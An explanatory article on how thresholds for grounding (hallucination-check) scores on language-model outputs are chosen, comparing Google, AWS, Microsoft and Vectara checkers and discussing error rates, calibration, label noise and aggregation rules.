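# Setting acceptance thresholds for AI outputs: how a cut-off on a grounding score is chosen and what it guarantees

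## What is a grounding score, and what does a threshold do with it?

A grounding score is a number that measures how far a given set of sources supports a text. Software computes it, usually with a language model or a smaller classifier, and people use it mostly to check text written by another language model. A threshold is the lowest score at which a system accepts the text. With a score and a threshold, the system can decide automatically whether to release a text. For example, a bank's chatbot drafts an answer, a checker scores the draft against the bank's documents, and the customer sees the answer only if its score meets the threshold.

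Large language models write fluently even when they lack facts, and some of what they write is invented, a failure known as hallucination. A common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step finds relevant documents and gives them to the model with the question. The model can still add details that aren't in the documents or mix up details that are. People could catch these errors by checking each answer against the documents, but not as fast as a chatbot replies. Google Cloud says its automatic check takes less than half a second, which is fast enough to run on every reply.

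Vendors also call this kind of number a support score, a groundedness score or a factual consistency score. All of these scores compare a text with the sources supplied, so a high score does not show that the sources are right.

### From a text to a decision

Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* gives the fullest public account of how a grounding score is computed. It documents a service that takes a text and a set of reference passages and returns scores and citations.

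The service first splits the text into claims. In the current version, each claim is a sentence, though other systems split sentences into smaller statements. The service sets aside sentences that assert nothing a source could support, such as "Here is what I found".

It then compares each remaining claim with the passages, of which a developer can supply up to 200. A claim counts as grounded only if the passages entail all of it. In Google's example, a sentence that names Google's founders correctly but gives the wrong founding year, 1975, is ungrounded as a whole. The score also depends on whom a sentence cites as its source. If a passage about Toronto lists "Wikipedia" as its author, it supports a sentence saying that Wikipedia calls Toronto the capital of Ontario more strongly than one attributing the same statement to the Ontario government.

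The service can give each claim its own score between 0 and 1 if the developer turns that option on. It also combines its findings into one support score for the whole text, which Google describes as loosely approximating the fraction of claims that the passages support.

The system then compares the score with the threshold and acts on the result. The crudest action is to block the text and show a stock message in its place. The grounding check in Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, can be set either to do this or to let the text through and only report the detection. Blocking can come too late if an application streams its answer piece by piece. *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, a user guide from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, warns that the user may then see an entire irrelevant answer before the check marks it as irrelevant.

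A system can also correct the text. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes an optional feature that sends a new request to the language model to rewrite an ungrounded sentence so that it fits the source. In its example, a medical summary names the patient as Kevin where the source has Jane, and the feature changes the name to Jane. The system may instead delete a sentence that has no content related to the source.

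### One wrong actor

Google's documentation lists the support scores its service gave to several short answers about the film *Titanic*, checked against two passages about the film. An answer with two correct sentences, one on the director and one on the year of release, scores 0.99. Another answer, which keeps the sentence about the director and adds "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet", scores 0.54.

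The second sentence is right about Winslet but wrong about Pitt, who was not in the film. Because of that one error, the whole sentence counts as ungrounded and receives no citation, and its true half adds nothing to the score. One of the two claims is supported, which makes a fraction of 0.5. The score of 0.54 is close to that, and the small gap shows what Google means by a loose approximation.

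Suppose a developer releases only answers that score 0.6 or more. The developer then withholds the answer that mentions Brad Pitt, including its correct sentence about the director. With a threshold of 0.5, the developer releases both sentences.

The outcome also depends on how the system splits the text into statements. A checker that used smaller statements would find three in the same answer: Cameron directed the film, Pitt starred in it, and Winslet starred in it. The source supports two of the three, so the answer would score 0.67 and pass a threshold of 0.6.

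Length also matters, because one unsupported sentence among twenty still leaves a supported fraction of 0.95. Google's service gives the same score to a *Titanic* answer in which it finds support for both sentences. A release rule based only on the combined score would treat these two texts the same. To keep out every unsupported sentence, including those in long texts, it works better to set the threshold on the scores of individual claims.

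### Three products, three scales

The best-known number in Google's documentation, 0.6, is the default citation threshold. According to Google Cloud's *CheckGroundingSpec*, the technical reference for the setting, this threshold determines whether the service must cite a passage for a claim. A higher value yields fewer but stronger citations. The setting as specified does not block any responses, although Google's introduction presents it as a way for chatbots to filter out doubtful ones. A developer who wants a rule for releasing responses has to write one using the support score, for which Google suggests no cut-off.

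Amazon Bedrock's threshold determines whether a response is released. The customer sets it anywhere from 0 to 0.99 (1 is not allowed because it would block everything), and Bedrock treats any response that scores lower as a hallucination. A second score, for relevance to the user's question, has its own threshold. For example, the source might give the capitals of the UK and Japan, and the user might ask for Japan's. The reply "London is the capital of the UK" would be grounded but irrelevant, and "London is the capital of Japan" would be relevant but ungrounded. AWS suggests 0.7 as a reasonable starting point for conversational and reasoning uses on the Standard tier, one of the check's two versions.

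According to Microsoft's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators*, its evaluator uses a language model to mark the response from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). A mark of 3 or more passes by default, but developers can change the pass mark. Microsoft's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators (classic)*, the page for an earlier version of the platform, gives an example in which the source gives Marie Curie's birthplace as Warsaw and the question is whether she was born in Paris. The answer "No, Marie Curie is born in Warsaw" earns a 5. A stricter Microsoft evaluator, Groundedness Pro, returns only true or false.

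| Product | What the score describes | Range | Published number | What that number governs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, check grounding | roughly, the fraction of sentences with support | score from 0 to 1 | 0.6, default | which citations appear |
| AWS, Bedrock contextual grounding check | how well the source grounds the response | threshold from 0 to 0.99 | 0.7, suggested start for some uses | whether the response is blocked or reported |
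| Microsoft, Groundedness evaluator | a model judge's mark for the response | mark from 1 to 5 | 3, default | whether the response gets the label "pass" |

These scores measure different things, so we can't conclude from the numbers that Amazon is stricter than Google, or that Microsoft's 3 out of 5 amounts to 0.6. Google's support score is close to a proportion, so 0.7 means that about seven sentences in ten have support. Amazon's is a confidence score, according to AWS's *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock can now detect hallucinations and safeguard apps* (2024), and a confidence of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the sentences have support. A 3 from Microsoft's judge is a middling mark on a scale of quality.

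The products also differ in what lowers a score. On Amazon's Classic tier, anything the source does not state lowers the score, even a reasonable inference or conversational phrasing. The Standard tier allows such content, so the same response can score differently on the two tiers, and AWS tells customers who switch tiers to retest their thresholds.

A new version of a checker can shift the scores just as much. *HHEM 2.1*, from the RAG software company Vectara, compares two generations of the company's own checker on a summary that names the director and writers of the film *Boyhood*, although the source doesn't name them. The first open version scored the summary 0.9788, and the later model scored it 0.2576. Almost any threshold in common use would accept the first score and reject the second.

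A language model used as a judge can give the same input different scores even when the set-up hasn't changed. *Evaluating AI Agents* (kaiqi, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, describes a test in which each judge scored the same input 100 times, with the setting that controls randomness at zero. The test used an evaluator of whether an AI agent had understood the user's intent, which has the same five-point scale and default pass mark of 3 as the groundedness evaluator. GPT-4.1 gave the input a 3 in 40 runs and a 4 in 60, while GPT-4o-mini gave it a 4 in 90 runs and a 5 in 10. Every run passes at the default mark, but with a pass mark of 4, GPT-4.1 would have failed the input in 40 runs and GPT-4o-mini in none.

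### The errors that a threshold makes

Since the scales have no common meaning, two thresholds have to be compared by the mistakes they allow. To identify those mistakes, people must decide in advance which outputs are good enough to release. This acceptance standard determines whether an output is good or bad, whatever the checker's score. The standard and the threshold together sort outputs into four groups. The counts below are invented and assume 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are bad.

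| | Good output | Bad output |
|---|---|---|
| Score at or above the threshold: accepted | rightly accepted: 810 | falsely accepted: 20 |
| Score below the threshold: blocked | falsely rejected: 90 | rightly rejected: 80 |

The false acceptance rate is the share of bad outputs that the threshold lets through, here 20 of 100, or 20%. The false rejection rate is the share of good outputs that it blocks, here 90 of 900, or 10%. Together, the two rates are the threshold's operating point. Raising the threshold can lower the false acceptance rate and raise the false rejection rate, but it can't move either in the opposite direction.

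Neither rate tells a user how often a released answer is bad. For that one needs the error rate among accepted outputs: of the 830 outputs that got through, 20 are bad, which is 2.4%. This figure depends on the base rate, the share of bad outputs before any filtering. Write *b* for the base rate, *a* for the false acceptance rate and *r* for the false rejection rate. Then

error rate among accepted outputs = *ba* / (*ba* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *r*)).

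The same checker, with the same threshold and operating point, lets through a larger share of errors when it filters a worse model's outputs. If 40% of the outputs are bad, the checker accepts 80 bad ones and 540 good ones out of 1,000, so the error rate among accepted outputs is 12.9%. Users see bad answers about five times as often as with the better model.

### Published error rates

A buyer who reads that 0.7 is a reasonable starting point would want to know the operating point at that threshold, but the documentation from Google, Amazon and Microsoft doesn't give operating points for the numbers in the table of products.

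Amazon came nearest in 2024, when it claimed in the AWS launch post that its guardrails filter over 75% of hallucinated responses in RAG and summarization work, which means a false acceptance rate below 25%. The post gave no threshold, test set or false rejection rate. Without a false rejection rate the figure means little, because a filter that blocks every response also removes every hallucinated one. In 2026, the AWS product page *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* described the grounding check but gave no error rate for it. The "up to 99% accuracy" on the same page is for a different safeguard, which tests responses against formal rules.

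Microsoft has published comparisons with human judgment for evaluators other than groundedness. kaiqi compared model judges' scores with those of seven human experts for four such evaluators. The newer version of the intent evaluator agreed with the experts on pass or fail 75.7% of the time, whereas human judges agree with one another 89 to 93% of the time.

Vectara discloses more. Its post on HHEM 2.1 reports precision and recall on AggreFact and RAGTruth, two public collections of texts labelled for hallucination. Recall here is the share of hallucinated texts that the checker catches, so one minus recall is the false acceptance rate. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are hallucinated, and it depends on the collection's base rate. The post gives no cut-off for these results. For the first version of the model, Vectara gave a cut-off of 0.5 and reported a balanced accuracy of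 0.764 on the SummaC benchmark. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good texts accepted and the share of bad texts caught. If Vectara measured it at that cut-off, the two error rates average about 24%, but we can't work out each rate from the average. Both could be 24%, or one could be 5% and the other 42%.

The defaults are therefore best used as starting points for testing. Even if a vendor gave both error rates, they would describe the checker's performance on the vendor's test texts, and the same checker may be more or less accurate on a hospital's discharge summaries or a bank's fee schedules.

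### Two meanings of "calibrate"

Vendors and researchers use "calibrate" for two different operations, and a reader who confuses them will expect more from a threshold than it provides.

In the first sense, a calibrated score can be read as a probability. About 80% of the claims that score 0.8 have support, as do about 30% of those that score 0.3. Anyone can test this by collecting many outputs with similar scores and having people label them. Vectara's *Hallucination Evaluation* applies this reading to whole summaries, claiming that a summary with a score of 0.95 has a 95% likelihood of being free of hallucinations. One bad summary with a high score does not refute this, because even with perfect calibration, about five in every hundred summaries that score 0.95 would contain a hallucination.

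In the second sense, to calibrate is to choose a setting using measurements. Microsoft uses the verb this way when it advises developers to calibrate the search parameters of a RAG system. To calibrate a threshold, people label a sample of outputs as good or bad, compare the scores of the two groups, and pick a cut-off. The sample is called a calibration set, which adds to the confusion because choosing a threshold from it doesn't change the scores.

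How well a score separates good texts from bad is different from how accurate it is as a probability. If a checker gives every good text 0.31 and every bad text 0.30, its scores are useless as probabilities, but a threshold of 0.31 separates the two groups perfectly. If a checker gives every text 0.9 and 90% of the texts are good, its score is calibrated, but any threshold either accepts every text or blocks every text. More generally, converting raw scores into probabilities without changing their order adds no new operating points and only changes the threshold at which each one occurs.

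Calibration in the first sense makes it possible to estimate the error rate among accepted outputs without fresh labels. Vectara suggests 0.5 as an initial threshold for its score. If the score is calibrated, a summary that only just passes is as likely as not to contain an error, but most accepted summaries should score higher. If the accepted summaries average 0.92, about 8% of them contain an error. The estimate depends on the calibration, which can fail on documents unlike those the vendor used to establish it.

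A score that measures a proportion can't be read as the probability that an answer is free of unsupported claims. The *Titanic* answer scored 0.54, but it contains an unsupported claim about Brad Pitt, so that probability is zero.

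## What does the score measure, and what can be wrong with an output that passes?

Researchers have measured the error rates that vendors leave out. They run a checker on texts that people have labelled as supported or unsupported and count how often its verdict matches the label. Much of this work relies on three public collections. LLM-AggreFact combines 11 datasets in which each claim comes with a document that may or may not support it. RAGTruth, one of the 11, contains summaries, answers to questions and texts based on structured data, written by six language models. FaithBench is small, with 75 articles and ten summaries of each.

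### Agreement with human labels

In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) ran five checkers on LLM-AggreFact with the threshold at 0.5. The two best were GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a small model built for checking claims, each with an average balanced accuracy of about 77%. On average, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B accepted 31% of the unsupported claims and rejected 16% of the supported ones. Its balanced accuracy ranged from 60% on ExpertQA, a set of long answers to questions, to almost 90% on Reveal, a set of language-model responses.

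Checkers with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. The two best checkers, GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck, both scored about 60% on ExpertQA, but GPT-4-turbo accepted 47% of the unsupported claims and rejected 32% of the supported ones, while Bespoke-MiniCheck accepted 33% and rejected 47%. On five of 14 datasets (Godbole and Jia count the four parts of RAGTruth separately), fewer than half of the claims flagged by either checker were flagged by both.

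All five checkers relied heavily on wording shared with the source. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims whose wording was closest to the source's, and they tended to reject supported claims that paraphrased it freely. This is worrying for anyone filtering text about medicines or prices, because a sentence copied from the source with one figure changed keeps nearly all of the source's wording.

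FaithBench is deliberately harder because it uses articles on which automatic detectors had often disagreed. In *FaithBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the collection, detectors reached only about 50% accuracy. Seven months later, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reported a balanced accuracy of 84.0% for OpenAI's o3-mini with a prompting method called FaithJudge, and 60.8% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B with the same method. Neither figure measures how well these checkers do on ordinary summaries, which should be easier.

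*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) reports even higher accuracies, between 90% and 96%, for a GPT model and a Gemini model on two datasets. But these figures measure agreement with labels that people had corrected after rechecking the examples where a model contradicted the dataset's label. On one dataset, the corrections alone raised the Gemini model's accuracy from 87.7% to 96.2%, so much of the checker's apparent error was error in the labels.

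### When people disagree

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for faulty labels in 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, 11 of them from LLM-AggreFact. Four language models checked each example. If a model contradicted the human label and three automatic judges found its reasoning sound, two people reviewed the case. Of the 344 cases reviewed, they found that 117 had the wrong original label (6.7% of all examples) and 159 were ambiguous (9.1%). They attributed only the other 68 to a mistake by the model.

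Most of the ambiguous cases are mundane. For example, one text uses "Red Devils" where the other uses "United", and only a reader who knows that both mean Manchester United can match them. In another case, the figure is 1000.3 in the document and 1000 in the claim. The two reviewers at first agreed on only 52.4% of the 344 contested cases.

After Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous cases, every checker scored higher. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 76.0 to 86.0 on macro F1, an accuracy measure that gives the supported and unsupported classes equal weight. MiniCheck rose by less and fell from second to fifth of nine. Corrections of this kind probably inflate the scores a little, because both reviews rechecked only examples where a model had disagreed with the label, and so missed any wrong label that the models agreed with.

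People agree even less about where an error lies. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two groups of annotators marked errors in the same summaries. In the longer summaries, the first group marked 176 errors and the second 154, but their marks had an F1 of only 0.34 on the more lenient of two measures, where 1 would mean identical marks. GPT-4o's marks scored 0.19 against the first group's.

The most recent evidence comes from *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, October 2026), a reproduction study in which two people independently labelled 300 claims with search results in front of them. They agreed on 78% of the claims that both had labelled for support. The automatic checker matched their verdict on 84% of the claims where they agreed.

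The two annotators agree on 78% of claims, which limits the accuracy a checker can show when it is scored against their labels. Suppose each claim has a right answer and both annotators make independent mistakes at the same rate. To agree 78% of the time, each must be right about 87% of the time, since 0.874² + 0.126² = 0.78. A perfect checker would then match each annotator on only about 87% of claims.

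Label errors distort the measured false acceptance rate most when bad outputs are rare. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are bad, and people mislabel 5% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones, they label 140 outputs as bad, of which 95 are bad and 45 are good. A perfect checker accepts those 45, so its measured false acceptance rate is 45 out of 140, or 32%, although its true rate is zero. Raising the threshold to lower the measured rate would only block good outputs.

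A second opinion on each label can catch careless mistakes. For ambiguous cases, people first have to agree on a rule, such as whether a rounded figure counts as supported. Better checkers or a better choice of threshold won't fix these labelling problems.

### Moving a threshold to other data

The false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate don't depend on the base rate, so a checker that behaved the same way on every dataset would always have the same operating point. In Godbole and Jia's results for Bespoke-MiniCheck, the operating point varies widely between datasets, even though the threshold is 0.5 for all of them.

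| Dataset | Kind of text | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | whole news summaries | 69.5% | 6.0% |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | summaries of dialogue | 47.5% | 8.4% |
| RAGTruth, recent news | news summaries | 42.2% | 5.5% |
| ExpertQA | long answers | 33.2% | 46.8% |
| RAGTruth, Yelp | texts based on structured data | 17.6% | 19.2% |
| FactCheck-GPT | ChatGPT responses | 9.3% | 35.3% |

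AggreFact-CNN is a special case, because it treats a whole summary of about three sentences as one claim. The two RAGTruth rows make a fairer comparison. They belong to the same collection and the same six models wrote the texts, yet a developer who had tested the checker on the Yelp texts would see more than twice the expected share of unsupported claims get through on news. (A change of data can also void the formal guarantees that some methods attach to a threshold.)

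Even on one kind of text, a threshold may not carry over from one language model's outputs to another's. Godbole and Jia tuned a threshold on one model's outputs in RAGTruth and then used it to estimate how often five other models made unsupported claims. On the Yelp texts, with an untuned threshold of 0.5, the estimates were off by 15.4 percentage points on average. Choosing a threshold so that the flagged share matched the human count cut the average error to 6.0 points, but choosing one for the highest balanced accuracy raised it to 19.3. So the threshold that best separates supported claims from unsupported ones can still give a poor estimate of how many are unsupported.

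In *HalluScan* (2026), thresholds tuned on domains full of hallucinations reached an F1 of 0.82 to 0.85 on similar domains, but only 0.06 on commonsense questions. Much of that gap could come from the base rates, because F1 combines precision and recall, and precision falls with the base rate. In the scientific domain 93% of the outputs were hallucinated, and in the commonsense domain 2.5%, so a rule that flagged every output would get an F1 of 0.96 on the scientific questions and 0.05 on the commonsense ones. The tuned thresholds did about as badly on commonsense questions as that rule, which suggests that they flagged far too much, but the domain had only five hallucinated outputs, too few to test any threshold properly.

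The same score can be high for one dataset and low for another. *BELIEFRAG* (2026) examined a system that answers a question only if its answerability score crosses a threshold. The median score varied by as much as 0.352 across six datasets, so a fixed threshold excluded very different shares of the cases. Converting the scores to probabilities with a formula fitted on one of the datasets reduced this variation to 0.048. This makes a shared threshold more sensible, though two datasets with the same median can still have quite different error rates.

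*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) tested thresholds on scores of a model's uncertainty and found that they did substantially worse when moved to another scoring method than when moved to another dataset. One would expect changing the checker to be riskier than changing the data for grounding scores too, since Vectara's two checkers gave the same *Boyhood* summary 0.98 and 0.26.

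### The evidence, the normaliser and the judge

Amatya and colleagues tested five methods of training language models to be more factual, using the same base model and benchmark for all five. Almost none of the methods produced a significant gain, partly because the rewards used in training favoured length, format or brevity. They also report that three choices in the scoring each changed the results more than any training method did.

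First, the score depends on the source of evidence. The checker, VeriScore, extracts claims from an answer and compares each with ten web search results. It found support for an average of 35% of the claims in each biography written by the untrained base model. When Amatya and colleagues gave VeriScore passages from the person's Wikipedia article instead, the figure for the same biographies fell to 14%. By comparison, under web search, no method that wrote long answers differed from the base model by more than seven points. The switch also changed the ranking, moving two methods from slightly below the base model to above it.

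Next comes the recall normaliser, a number that stands for how many supported claims a full answer should contain. A plain fraction of supported claims rewards an answer that makes one safe statement and stops. To counter this, researchers combine the fraction, *P*, with a recall term:

*R* = min(1, *S*/*K*), F1@*K* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

where *S* is the number of supported claims and *K* is the normaliser. Consider an answer with 24 claims of which 12 are supported, so that *P* is 0.5. With *K* at 5, recall is 1 and the combined score is 0.67. With *K* at 29, recall is 0.41 and the score drops to 0.45. The usual practice sets *K* to the median number of claims in the answers under comparison, which means that one text's score depends on which other models happen to be in the study. Moving *K* from 5 to 29 cost the base model 0.11 on biographies, while the methods that wrote long answers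 stayed within about 0.03 of it at any given *K*.

The third choice is the judge model, which graded short answers as correct or incorrect. Replacing GPT-4o with the open model gpt-oss-120b changed up to a third of the grades on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The scoring choices changed the scores more than training improved them, since the gains were small, but they didn't hide large losses in accuracy. Two of the training methods lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA by about 18 and 25 points, and the losses appeared under both judges.

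The change of evidence is the most instructive for someone who sets thresholds. With a threshold of 0.3, an answer with the base model's average score would pass when checked against web search results and fail when checked against Wikipedia, even though the model, the checker and the threshold stayed the same. A company changes the evidence in much the same way when it replaces its document search or reorganises its archive. The extraction step is unstable even when everything is held constant. Two runs of VeriScore produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers, so the denominator of the fraction can change from one run to the next.

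### Supported, but not good enough

Even a checker that detected support perfectly would pass several kinds of bad answer, because an answer can be supported by the given source and still be false or useless.

An answer can pass and still be false because its source is wrong. Suppose a bank raises a transfer fee from £10 to £15 but leaves the old price list in its archive. If the chatbot answers that the fee is £10, the old price list supports this, so the answer gets the top score. Google Cloud calls the passages that a developer supplies "facts", but its service doesn't check whether they are true. Adding the new price list may not lower the score, because Google's definition requires only one passage to support a claim. Karpowicz (2025) argues in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* that, in general, evidence can certify that an answer is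 supported but not that it is true, and that people have to decide what counts as evidence. Raising the threshold can't exclude a false claim that already has the highest possible score, so the remedy is to keep the documents up to date.

The opposite problem is a true claim that the sources don't contain. For example, a report says that a factory opened in Lyon, and the summary says that it opened in Lyon, France. FaithBench has a separate label, "benign", for additions that are absent from the article but supported by general knowledge. VeriScore gives a true claim without retrieved support the same label as a false one. In the reproduction study, the Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported, which is little reason to think the rest were false. A strict threshold removes true but unsupported claims along with invented ones. Whether that is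 a loss depends on the use. A travel site can tolerate the addition of "France", but a court may want a summary of testimony to contain only what the witness said.

Checkers also reject claims that the evidence they were given supports. Where the two annotators in the reproduction study agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. Godbole and Jia mostly found the opposite, that checkers were more likely to accept bad claims than to reject good ones. Which error is more common evidently depends on the checker and the material, so it is unsafe to assume that a grounding check errs mainly by rejecting good claims.

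An answer can mislead by omission even if every claim in it is supported. If a leaflet says a medicine is safe for adults except during pregnancy, the answer "This medicine is safe for adults" might well score 1, yet it could harm a pregnant reader. The checker scores only the sentences in the answer, so it can't detect a missing one. The recall term in F1@*K* doesn't solve this, because any supported claim counts towards *K*, so a fact about the tablet's colour or manufacturer counts as much as the warning. A system that deletes low-scoring sentences can also cause the problem by deleting the warning. To catch omissions, somebody has to list what an answer must contain and check for it separately.

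An output can also pass with claims that are supported but don't answer the question. In an example from Amatya and colleagues, a model asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, wrote that it had no information about him and then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil. This scored 0.93 on a measure close to the fraction of supported claims. About two fifths of the long biographies contained at least one supported but irrelevant claim. Leaving such claims out of the count lowered the share of supported claims by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on a set of general factual requests. These drops are probably too large, because the language model that judged relevance was right on only 55% of the claims it removed, judging by the cases where both annotators agreed. Amazon's separate relevance score addresses the same problem.

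### One unsupported claim in twenty

The remaining problem is that an average can hide a serious error. Suppose a hospital's system writes a discharge summary with 20 claims. Nineteen are right, but the other gives a dose of 50 mg where the record has 5 mg. The supported fraction is 0.95, which would pass any of the thresholds that vendors suggest. The score would be the same if the one error were a wrong room number instead of a wrong dose.

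A longer answer dilutes each error and also has more places where an error can occur. If each claim is supported with probability *p*, independently of the others, an answer with *n* claims contains at least one unsupported claim with probability 1 − *pⁿ*. When *p* is 0.98, this probability is 10% for five claims, 33% for 20 and 64% for 50. To reduce it to 5% for 20-claim answers, *p* would have to be about 0.9974, or one unsupported claim in 390.

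Real errors aren't independent, and they tend to cluster where a model has misread the source. Clustering leaves more answers free of errors for the same total number of errors. In Godbole and Jia's figures for summaries of dialogue, two models had similar rates of unsupported sentences, 19.2% and 19.7%, but 49% of the first model's summaries contained at least one, against 38% of the second's. Either the first model wrote longer summaries or it spread its errors more evenly. Because the share of error-free answers can't be calculated from a claim-level error rate alone, anyone who needs it has to count the answers that contain no errors.

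A checker's mistakes also grow when they are counted by summary instead of by sentence. For the first of those two models, GPT-4-turbo flagged 6.3% of the sentences, while people flagged 19.2%, a gap of 13 points. It found errors in 19% of the summaries, while people found them in 49%, a gap of 30 points.

### Averaging, the worst claim and weights

A system that scores claims separately must combine the scores into one decision. It can average them, take the lowest, or take a weighted average that counts some claims more. The table applies all three rules to invented discharge summaries with 20 claims each. For simplicity, a supported claim scores 1 and an unsupported claim scores 0. In the weighted average, the claim about the dose has a weight of 20 and each of the other 19 claims has a weight of 1.

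| Discharge summary | Average | Worst claim | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| every claim supported | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| one minor claim unsupported | 0.95 | 0 | 0.97 |
| three minor claims unsupported | 0.85 | 0 | 0.92 |
| the dose unsupported | 0.95 | 0 | 0.49 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the plain average releases the summary with the wrong dose and blocks the one with three minor slips, even though the wrong dose is more dangerous to a patient. The plain average suits uses where errors are about equally serious and readers can check for themselves, such as comparing two models on thousands of texts.

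People seem to average too, even when told to apply a stricter rule. Most summary benchmarks count a summary as faithful only if every sentence is supported. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether human labels follow that rule. They had five language models judge each sentence, then compared the human label for the whole summary with the average and the lowest of the sentence verdicts. The average matched the human labels better than the lowest did for all five models on two of four benchmarks, one of them with 20,000 summaries, and for three of the five models on the other two.

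Model errors alone could make the average look better than the lowest verdict, because wrongly flagging one good sentence drops the lowest verdict to zero but hardly moves the average. Zhang and colleagues had a person label 492 sentences, a fairly small sample, and found the models accurate enough to rule out this explanation. They also examined summaries that people had labelled faithful although all five models flagged a sentence. These made up 40% of the "faithful" summaries in AggreFact-Other, a benchmark of 644 summaries. An annotator rechecked 28 of the flagged sentences and found that 22 were unsupported.

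If the labels are lenient, a checker that averages will match them better than one that applies the strict rule, so the usual accuracy table will rank it higher. A team that wants no unsupported claims should have people label each claim, because a single verdict on the whole text may hide the errors it cares about.

Scoring an answer by its worst claim does enforce the strict rule, and padding the answer with safe statements doesn't raise the score. But one false alarm blocks the whole answer. Bespoke-MiniCheck's lowest false rejection rate in Godbole and Jia's tests was 5.5% per claim. At that rate, if mistakes are independent, an answer with 20 supported claims passes only 32% of the time. The rule also treats a wrong room number and a wrong dose alike.

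Weights bring the decision closer to what matters to the reader, but somebody has to set them, and the system has to identify which claims are about doses. Length can still dilute a weighted average. The same wrong dose that gives a 20-claim summary a score of 0.49 would give a 100-claim summary a score of 0.83. A hospital can avoid this by applying the worst-claim rule to doses, allergies and diagnoses, and an average to everything else, so that the number of other claims doesn't affect whether a wrong dose gets through.

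## How do people decide how good is good enough?

A hospital that checks doses more strictly than room numbers has judged that a wrong dose does more harm. Labelled data can inform that judgement by showing, for example, that a threshold lets through 20% of the bad summaries and blocks 10% of the good ones, but they can't show whether the hospital should accept those error rates.

Vendors leave the question to the customer. Gupta (2024), in *Use Guardrails to prevent hallucinations in generative AI applications*, tells users of Amazon's grounding check to adjust the threshold to their "accuracy tolerance", and suggests that a customer-facing finance application may need a high threshold. Gupta doesn't explain how a bank would work out its tolerance. The bank could estimate the harm of each kind of error, match the error rate of human work, choose an error rate it considers acceptable, or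 have a panel judge examples.

### Weighing the two errors

Sometimes it is obvious which error is worse. In *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, a guide from the testing organisation ETS, Zieky and Perie point out that licensing a bad pilot does more harm than turning away a good one. For most school tests, they see no agreement on which error is worse, and they call the choice a matter of values.

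Even people who agree on the values need to know how often each error will occur. *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot with two versions. The strict version gives a harmful reply to 0.2% of risky prompts and refuses 12% of harmless requests. The lenient version gives a harmful reply to 1% and refuses 2%. If the chatbot receives 1,000 prompts of each kind, the strict version gives eight fewer harmful replies than the lenient one but makes 100 more needless refusals. It is therefore the better choice for anyone who thinks a harmful reply is more than 12.5 times as bad as a needless refusal. If only one prompt in 100 is risky, preventing the same eight harmful replies leads to 9,900 more needless refusals, and a harmful reply would have to be about 1,240 times as bad to justify the strict version.

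Few people, when asked, can say how many times more serious it is to release a bad answer than to withhold a good one. Zieky and Perie suggest a way to find this ratio for exam candidates, and it works as well for answers. A person imagines 100 answers, 50 good and 50 bad, that must be released or withheld as a batch. If they would withhold the batch, they consider one with 70 good and 30 bad, and keep adjusting the mix until they can't decide. Someone who can't decide at 75 good and 25 bad regards releasing a bad answer as three times as serious as withholding a good one. A simple formula turns that ratio into a threshold.

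Some developers state only which error they consider worse. The 2025 paper *Stakeholder Suite* describes a tool that maps arguments in public debates and checks each one against its source. Its developers' priority was to keep unsupported arguments from users. They compared versions of the checker's instructions on 739 examples and accepted that the best one would discard some good arguments. They gave no ratio, so readers can't tell how many good arguments they would have given up to stop one more unsupported one.

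### Human work as the yardstick

Where people already do the job, their error rate can serve as a standard. If a bank's call-centre staff quote the wrong fee in 3% of calls, a chatbot that does so in 2% looks acceptable. For the comparison to mean much, the bank has to count errors the same way for both, on the same mix of questions.

Matching human performance also means accepting its faults. Gene Glass (1976), in *Standards and Criteria*, criticised California for setting the pass mark of a school proficiency exam at the median score of graduating seniors. Such a mark shows how a candidate ranks among other students, but not whether those students know enough. Zieky and Perie reply, in effect, that every standard draws on knowledge of what people can do, since nobody would require pupils to run a mile in three minutes. Both points apply to the bank. The 3% shows what is achievable, but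 a chatbot that matches it is not good enough if 3% is already too high for staff.

People often accept fewer errors from a machine than from a colleague. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* reports a 2022 poll of staff at a Danish hospital's radiology department, which asked how often people and AI may make mistakes in reports on knee osteoarthritis. The 44 staff included in the analysis accepted an average error rate of 11.3% from people and 6.8% from AI. Their answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points on each question. The analysis left out a forty-fifth person, who would have accepted errors in 80% of the AI's reports. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms* reports a survey of 3,086 people in Germany. Respondents underestimated the error rates of algorithms for credit scoring and for predicting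 reoffending, and the rates they would accept were even lower than their estimates.

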